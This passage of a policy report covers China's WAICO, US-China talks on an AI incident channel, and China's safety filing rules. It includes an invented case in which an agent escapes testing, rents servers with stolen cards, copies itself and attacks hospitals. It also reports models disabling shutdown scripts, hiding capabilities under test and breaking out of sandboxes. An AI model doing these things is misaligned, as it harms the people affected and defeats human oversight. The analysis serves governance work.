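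That makes 37, but on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, put the number of founding members at 38, as the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. Chinese officials use "founding member" for any state that signed early, whether or not it has ratified.

The list does not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union. India, which hosted the New Delhi summit, is also absent, as are Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. All three belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, so their absence suggests that WAICO is not simply BRICS under another name.

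The signatories are not a closed bloc, since Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. SESEC describes WAICO as that partnership's counterpart for developing countries. Seven Southeast Asian states have signed, but Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand are not on the list. Each Asian government has its own reasons for joining or waiting.

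### What has happened since the signing

WAICO has done very little so far. According to SESEC, it was still settling its leadership in August. China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, and two more ratifications were still needed. Three days later Guo still spoke of preparations, and said China would work to make the organisation operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

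The concrete offers have come from China. At the July conference Xi promised 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for people from developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and Africa and an AI system for weather warnings. That is about 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred countries, which could help a ministry train a few specialists but would not change a country's ability to build or test advanced models. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO looks mostly like a way to group work that China was already doing with individual countries.

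### The arguments over WAICO

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres argued that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI and that every nation needs a say in how it is governed. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution in the field.

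Guterres is right about the aims, since access for developing countries, non-discrimination and support for the UN appear in both the Initiative and the agreement. But the form differs, because in 2023 China supported discussing a new institution within the UN framework, and in 2026 it invited governments to Shanghai to sign a treaty for WAICO, which is independent of the UN. Article 3 does commit WAICO to promoting "convergence" with the UN's work. Developing Telecoms notes that membership is open to any state, without conditions on values or system of government. This is consistent with China's objection to exclusive groups, although the Council must approve each applicant.

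Some observers think the organisation is a rival to the UN's own efforts, meant to set standards and create dependence on China before the UN agrees anything binding. Others think it could complement those efforts, because its training programmes resemble a fund for AI skills, data and computing power that Guterres has proposed. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of four experts in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second about the substance of the work. The agreement supports his view of the substance but doesn't show what China intends, which will be easier to judge once the Council has a budget and a work programme.

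Critics also expect WAICO to spread Chinese technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, calls it a route for bringing the Global South onto Chinese AI systems. The agreement favours no country's products, but of the 37 signatories listed, only China has companies building models close to the frontier. A service that matches buyers with suppliers would therefore mostly help Chinese suppliers. Encouraging open-source development, another of WAICO's functions, would help them too, since China's leading developers publish many of their models with open weights. Chinese firms could also donate to the organisation if the Council agreed.

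It is less certain that this will work. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not very successful, though this offer is more attractive than most. Wide use of the models also does not guarantee much income. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that developers who give their models away find it hard to charge for them. The offer may still be good for a developing country, because a cheap model it can run on its own machines leaves it less dependent on a foreign supplier than a subscription would.

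Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, makes a more political objection in the same collection. Caster argues that China uses respect for sovereignty to make state control of information look normal. The agreement does not require any member to censor anything, but Caster's concern is that institutions train officials, set standards and build networks until, over time, one country's habits pass for international good practice. Article 2 gives critics little basis for opposing this, because the purposes it lists mention ethics and trust but not human rights. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, by contrast, has human rights in its title.

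The criticism most relevant to safety is that WAICO puts little weight on frontier risk, and the agreement supports this criticism. One of its four purposes concerns risk, and none of the functions Magliveras lists is specifically about testing models or responding to incidents. Graylin found similar priorities in Shanghai. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and developers treated it mainly as a matter of compliance.

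By contrast, Xi spoke of losing control of AI in his own speech a day after the signing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as his first known mention of that risk in particular, although Arcesati is not sure that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by the phrase. Xi also called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response. Graylin and colleagues report that one leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The speech did not change the agreement.

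The Council could still take up frontier risk under its power to coordinate technical standards. Blablová points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their own rules than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO would make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of these Chinese models. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluations, similar to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. China would have to want such a standard, since its companies would be the main ones tested. The other members would have to press for it while also hoping for cheap models and training from China.

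## What China and the United States have agreed

The United States is not a founder of WAICO, and China deals with the US directly on AI. Between November 2023 and November 2026 the two countries' presidents discussed AI at five meetings. They agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold a regular dialogue on AI, and that each government should have a way to tell the other about AI incidents. None of this is in a treaty, and most of it is known only from separate American and Chinese accounts.

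| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | A government dialogue on AI | Close |
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; concern about misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objection to American restrictions | In tone only |
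| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Full |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement in the first days; Trump said the leaders had talked about guardrails | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI | Partial |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an incident channel | A dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and an incident channel | Close |
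| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must be involved in major military action | Xi: the two countries should keep AI under human control | Weak |

### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met outside San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. AI was a minor item at the meeting. In an assessment for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Yukon Huang wrote that the results the White House valued most were China's help against the fentanyl trade and the return of military talks.

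Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the internet regulator and other agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought AI safety specialists. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a channel for managing specific risks. The two governments later agreed to a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

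The most solid result came in Lima in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded the point. They gave up little, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. They agreed on no way to check compliance, and an outsider would struggle to tell how far a commander was relying on software. Still, the commitment gives critics a clearer test than any other US-China statement on AI, because a government that automated a launch decision would be breaking a promise its own president had made in public.

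### The dialogue returns under Trump

The Trump administration at first showed little enthusiasm for AI safety talks with China, and Geopolitechs notes that the two governments dealt mostly with chip exports. This began to change when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

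The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and Trump was less definite. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said they had talked about it, but that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

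Observers differed over how valuable this was. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" (Fudan CGAIG, 2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

The first AI talks of Trump's second term followed on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that a dialogue now existed and that the two sides might meet again in about two months, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work.

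Relations were tense that month because US agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. But in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which gave officials on both sides a recent example of the danger they were discussing.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published accounts of the visit within a day of his departure. Their passages on AI are almost identical. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" followed by the incident channel. The Chinese foreign ministry lists the same two items in the same order. Officials probably negotiated the wording together, which makes this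 a firmer agreement than the one in May.

The White House said the exchange would take place "by November" and the ministry said "in November", so an exchange in October would have fit only the White House's wording. Yonhap interpreted the American date as referring to the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen. The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the ministry continued to call it AI.

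China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than the ministry's list, telling reporters that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang did not specify whose misuse the two countries would prevent. He may have been making the same point about non-state actors that Bessent made in May, but in Geneva the Americans had complained about misuse by China itself.

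The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The list includes nothing on how the military line would relate to the AI channel, so if an AI-controlled drone strayed across a border, officials might not know which one to use.

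### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected officials in the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Pre-release testing is a more practical subject than "risks and benefits" because specialists can compare methods without first agreeing on policy.

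It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. That conversation may have been the exchange, in which case both governments kept to their dates. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting mentions no separate session between officials. Xi said that the two sides' teams needed to keep communicating, but he was talking about the relationship as a whole.

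The presidents agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the Chinese account. Unless the two governments publish what the guardrails are, outsiders cannot tell whether either country is keeping to them.

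Bessent went further on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying in the interview both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first rule but might be acceptable under the second.

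The Chinese account does not confirm either version. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a recommendation, and it does not mention armed forces. It is compatible with what Bessent said, and Chinese officials may have preferred a broader phrase. But China refused to endorse the 2024 blueprint on military AI, so agreeing to a similar rule would be a real change in its position, and one American official's account is weak evidence of that. The Lima statement remains the only promise about military AI that both governments have put in writing after a meeting of their presidents.

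Xinhua used the Chinese for "super intelligence" only when relaying Trump's words, listing it with farm goods and energy as a field in which Trump wanted more cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The plan could include AI. Disputes over AI chips and export controls were unresolved when the leaders parted, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

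### What an incident channel needs

If an AI agent accidentally breaks into a foreign network, a quick message from the country it came from could stop the victims from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack and retaliating.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that such a system could be the first the two countries have built specifically for AI crises. Sun thought it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. After the Washington summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments have publicly described the channel only in general terms, though they may have settled more in private.

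China and the United States first need to agree on which incidents warrant an alert. The September texts cover "AI incidents" of any kind, Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, and his November speech covered "serious" ones. "National security" would be a poor test, because in China the term extends to the political order. A Chinese official could argue that an American chatbot spreading banned political material met that test, and an American official would think that absurd.

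The United States and the Soviet Union made a narrower agreement in 1971. Each would immediately notify the other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI equivalent might be a system running on other people's computers that its operator can no longer stop. Engineers could check whether that was true without first agreeing on what counts as a threat to the state.

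The choice of contacts matters as much. Bessent and He, who led the September talks, are economic officials, and neither the US Treasury nor a vice-premier's office is an obvious place to receive a technical warning at night. The channel needs an office on each side with staff on duty at all hours, secure equipment, translators, and a list of experts to call.

A deadline is harder to set, because the facts of a cyberattack can take weeks to establish. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing to other countries for about two days, until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires notice of such accidents "forthwith". China and the United States are both parties to the convention, under which a state first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds details as it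 learns them. An AI channel could work the same way, with a short alert within an hour or two and a fuller account the next day.

The first message could be very short. It would have to state which networks were under attack, when the attack began, whether the operator still had any control, and whether a government had ordered the operation. It should also name someone to call back. A standard form in both languages would save time and reduce the risk of mistranslation.

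Secrecy is the hardest part because the details that would most help a victim are also the most sensitive. If the sender describes the software flaw that an agent is exploiting, defenders can fix it, but the receiving country's spies can also exploit it elsewhere. A full account of the model would show a rival how capable it is. An alert could also expose the sender to sanctions or lawsuits. Officials would probably be more willing to send alerts if the two sides agreed to share the signs of an attack rather than details of the model behind it, and not to use an alert as grounds for punishment.

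### An invented case

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that looks for security flaws. Without being told to, the agent gets out of its test environment and uses stolen card details to rent servers in Singapore. It then copies itself there and starts breaking into the computers of an American hospital group.

| Time | What happens | What the public agreements leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
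| Hour 0 | The agent copies itself to the servers in Singapore | Whether an escape counts as an incident before it harms anyone |
| Hour 3 | The company's engineers notice and fail to stop it | How a company's report reaches the people who run the channel |
| Hour 6 | Hospital booking systems fail, and American investigators trace the attack to the company's account | Whether the victim's government can use the channel to ask questions, and whether the other side must answer |
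| Hour 8 | Chinese officials learn what has happened | Which office sends the alert and who has to approve it |
| Hour 10 | The alert reaches Washington | Who receives it and what it must contain |
| Hour 14 | American experts ask which flaws the agent is exploiting | How to share them without giving away a weapon |
| Day 3 | The hosting company shuts down the last server | Who should have warned Singapore, and whether Washington may punish the Chinese company |

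The four hours before the alert reaches Washington are the most dangerous. By hour 6, American officials have evidence that points to China, patients are suffering, and nobody has offered an innocent explanation. If the Chinese side waits until it is certain of the facts or a senior leader approves the text, that period could last days.

The Americans would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. An alert is more convincing if it includes details the receiver can use immediately, such as the addresses of the servers and a way to recognise the agent's traffic. An attacker would be reluctant to share these details, since doing so would end the operation. The details are not proof, because a state could sacrifice a minor operation to protect a bigger one, but they would give the Americans a reason to wait before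 retaliating.

The same gaps would remain if the company were American and the hospitals Chinese. Lim and Kok point out that the plans leave out the private sector, although a company would usually be the first to know. Singapore is not part of the arrangement either, even though the attack runs through its territory and its authorities could help stop it.

### Lessons from earlier hotlines

The United States and China have set up direct lines before, one between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. The difficulty has usually been getting someone to answer. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence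 secretary, Lloyd Austin, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

In both cases Beijing blamed Washington for the crisis and refused to talk as a form of protest. Chinese strategists have also argued that hotlines encourage American forces to patrol near China's coast, because having a way to manage accidents makes the patrols seem safer. This argument is weaker for an escaped AI agent, since neither government would be deliberately taking a risk that the channel might encourage. But China could close the AI channel during a quarrel about something else. In August 2022 it cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

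*Don't Blink*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that Trump wants to deal with Xi directly, while Xi prefers envoys to work matters out before leaders meet. Neither approach suits an emergency that unfolds in hours. Duty officers would need standing permission to send and answer a first alert without asking a minister, and they would need practice. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963, exchange test messages every hour so that they can find faults or untrained clerks before a crisis.

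The closest precedent did not last. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for cases that ran into trouble. Officials held three rounds of talks before Obama left office, but the arrangement faded during Trump's first term. The AI channel depends just as heavily on the relationship between the two leaders, who currently get on well.

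### What experts in both countries propose

Specialists have used unofficial talks, where people outside government can test ideas without committing anyone, to fill in some of the missing detail. At one such meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI. Systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without human approval, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. The agent in the invented case crosses both lines, so they could also serve as a threshold for alerts.

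Tsinghua CISS has published a proposal to begin the renewed dialogue with misuse of AI by non-state actors, especially in cyberattacks and biology. Terrorists and criminals threaten both countries, so neither government has to admit a fault of its own to discuss them. But starting there postpones the harder conversation about what the two states do to each other's networks. A focus on misuse would also leave out an AI agent that escaped without anyone misusing it.

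American proposals put more weight on how to conduct the talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides regularly exchange research and plans for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, without trading concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models could follow once they had rebuilt some trust. Talks about export controls would proceed separately, which would keep the dialogue from stalling over chips. Beijing would find it difficult to accept this separation in full, because Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to object to those controls.

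Before the Beijing summit, NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign policy organisation, called for a broader channel like the one between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi. Senior officials could use it to deal with an AI incident that was also a military or diplomatic crisis.

The experts disagree most about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun thinks the alert system can work without trust, because the two sides only have to accept that they share certain vulnerabilities. Sun is probably right about alerts, since each country benefits from knowing that an attack was an accident, even if it distrusts the other about everything else. Chen's point applies better to testing, because a government that explains how it checks a model for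 dangerous abilities has to reveal some of what it knows about them, and a rival could learn from that.

Chinese officials and state media want the dialogue to cover more than alerts and shared methods. A commentary from the state-run website China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), lists limits on AI use, responses to sudden hazards and global rules as possible topics. In October Wang Yi said that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His proposal fits poorly with China's argument that a few powerful countries should not write the rules for everyone else. It also goes well beyond what Bessent has described, and the US administration, which rejects international control of AI, is unlikely to draft global rules with Beijing.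 Comparing ways to test models is a more realistic goal for the dialogue's next session.

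## The Chinese approach: approval before public release

If Chinese and American officials do compare how they test AI models, the Chinese side can start with a test that companies in China already have to pass. The test is part of filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and mostly covers what a chatbot says. China's guidance on more serious dangers, such as a model that escapes human control, is newer and is not binding.

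### Who has to file

Seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies jointly issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They also cover selling access to a model through a programming interface, which lets other companies build the model into their own products.

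The duty to file is narrower, applying under Article 17 only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. A chatbot that will discuss the news or write a social media post clearly qualifies, while a tool that only removes noise from recordings probably does not. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. Apps that simply use a model that has already been filed can complete a shorter registration with a local office of the CAC, and 105 did so in 2024.

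The Measures exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank, for example, can give its staff an internal assistant without filing. The exemption applies however capable the model is, so a company could train the most powerful model in the country and use it internally without submitting anything under these rules. That makes sense in a law about public content, but it leaves out dangers that arise before launch, such as an agent escaping its test environment.

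The Measures do not mention open-weight models either. A developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no public service could argue that it has nothing to file, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights would still have to file.

### The safety assessment

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how providers can assess a service. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. But it is meant to support filing, so a provider that ignored it would struggle to show that its own assessment was good enough.

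The provider first checks its training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, it takes a random sample, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It samples again after collection, with the same limit. It then filters all the data and checks the result. Staff review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

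"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The provider also needs people's consent to use their personal information, contracts for any data it buys, and records of where its other data came from.

The provider then tests the model itself. The standard adds two risks to the 29, inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, and the provider writes banks of test questions covering all 31.

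| What the test measures | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in both checks |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

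The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions the model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so the provider can't rely on a separate filter to delete bad answers.

The provider also keeps a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords and updates it every week. It updates the question banks every month, checks the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that make it misbehave), and assesses it again after any important upgrade.

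### Review and penalties

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing, but it does not explicitly require them before launch and sets the regulator no deadline. In practice, the CAC expects providers to complete the filing first, which makes the procedure close to licensing. The provider usually applies to the CAC's provincial office, which examines the documents and tests the service before officials in Beijing decide. Regulators can also inspect a service later, and the provider must then explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

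Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helps write China's AI guidance, said the intended system would combine company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The outside checks matter because a provider assessing itself both writes the test questions and grades the answers.

Most penalties for breaking the Measures come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws contain no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to fix the problem by a certain date. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC can also arrange for the authorities to block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

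According to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, supports AI development and expands enforcement. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the worst failures, such as letting banned content spread with especially serious consequences, to 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million). Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* notes that the CAC often summons a company for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, giving it a chance to fix the problem. Even the maximum fine is small for a company the size of Alibaba, and losing a popular service for a month would hurt it much more.

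### Rules for particular kinds of AI

China has no general AI law. It has regulated one kind of service at a time, and a single product can fall under several sets of rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the dates for most of these rules.

| Rules | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force since 1 March 2022 | File influential algorithms and explain to users how they work |
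| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | In force since 10 January 2023 | Label artificial content and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI services | In force since 15 August 2023 | Assess the service and file it |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels |
| AI ethics review | Issued 20 March 2026 | Set up an ethics committee for risky work, with expert review for some of it |
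| AI agents | Guidance issued 8 May 2026 | None yet that a company could breach |
| Human-like companion services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Assess the service, protect minors and discourage addiction |

The labelling rules require companies that generate content such as cloned voices or realistic videos to add a visible or audible label to it, and to put a second label in the file's metadata identifying where it came from. Platforms that spread the content must check for the metadata label and tell users when they find one or detect other signs that AI generated the content.

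The companion rules cover services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional contact. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and after every two hours of continuous use they must remind users how long they have been talking. If a user seems in danger of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

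A company must assess a companion service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the company has done the assessment before they list the app. Fines are very low, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) even when someone has come to harm, but regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service.

China does not yet have binding rules specifically for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Three government bodies issued guidance on agents in May 2026, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The three bodies want users to have the final say over what an agent does. They also plan filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but would rely largely on self-assessment for office and entertainment tools.

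Some of this may soon become compulsory. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that China Mobile was leading work on a mandatory national standard for AI agents, with activity logs, an emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Some of those consulted objected that the definition of an agent was still unclear and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology. A mandatory standard for AI companion services was further along, and its drafters expected approval in April 2027.

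China may adopt a general AI law, but it has no firm plan to do so. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025, which mentioned only legislative work to support the healthy development of AI. Legislators could respond to Xi's July 2026 call for new laws with a general law or with additional narrow rules.

### Loss of control and misuse

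China's most detailed official thinking on frontier risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has revised every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, added a principle of preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap" because the aim had grown from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control.

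Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework warns that extremists and terrorists could misuse AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It advises developers to keep sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, it calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats misuse and loss of control as two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and notes that both appear in the framework.

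The advice on open-weight models was less substantial. Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, including the risk that criminals would use them to train malicious models. But they found the remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Such assessment would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a sound model and removed its safeguards.

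TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is much more specific about how a model might get out of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that hid what they could do once they detected a test, and models that broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

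Limits on AI agents are useful, but several of the incidents in version 3.0 involve models getting around the kind of limits that Chinese experts commonly cited in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs. The experts thought that American stories of runaway agents assumed unlimited resources and permissions, when in reality people could cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or switch it off.

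Version 3.0 still describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because a country could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A chip embargo and a model that resists shutdown can appear in the same list only because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told China Daily that version 3.0 is a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first version, TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second version, it sought organisations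 to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

The planned shutdown requirement for agents fits their prediction. TC260 also has a new working group on AI security, chaired by the head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group's 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It would be a natural choice to write a standard for testing dangerous abilities. Some companies have made voluntary pledges, but Chinese developers currently have no specific duty to check whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

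### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study of it, concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it was not set up to test models itself.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, and the association's address and telephone number are there. Its best-known figures are the former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the State Council adviser Xue Lan.

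These people can reach senior officials, and several have worried publicly about catastrophic risk for years. Some member institutions also test models, including for whether they would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. The association's leaders credibly claim to have the government's support, but its exact relationship with the state is ambiguous. It has shown no sign of having the power to demand access to a company's model or delay a release. If its experts found something alarming, they would have to persuade the CAC or a ministry to act.

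CnAISDA's diplomatic role may shrink too. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the new organisation in Shanghai, now called WAICO, would replace it as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. This seems partly right. WAICO can speak for its member governments at the UN, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom belongs to it. CnAISDA, as a network of Chinese scientists, is still the more suitable partner for technical talks with the British and American institutes.

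### The case for the system and the main objection

The best argument for China's approach is that a provider knows what it has to do, and a regulator can block the release if the provider fails to do it. The Chinese standard requires a company to ask 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to 900 of them, which no international declaration on AI has required. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud all helped to draft the standard, so the companies have little basis for objecting that outsiders chose the figures.

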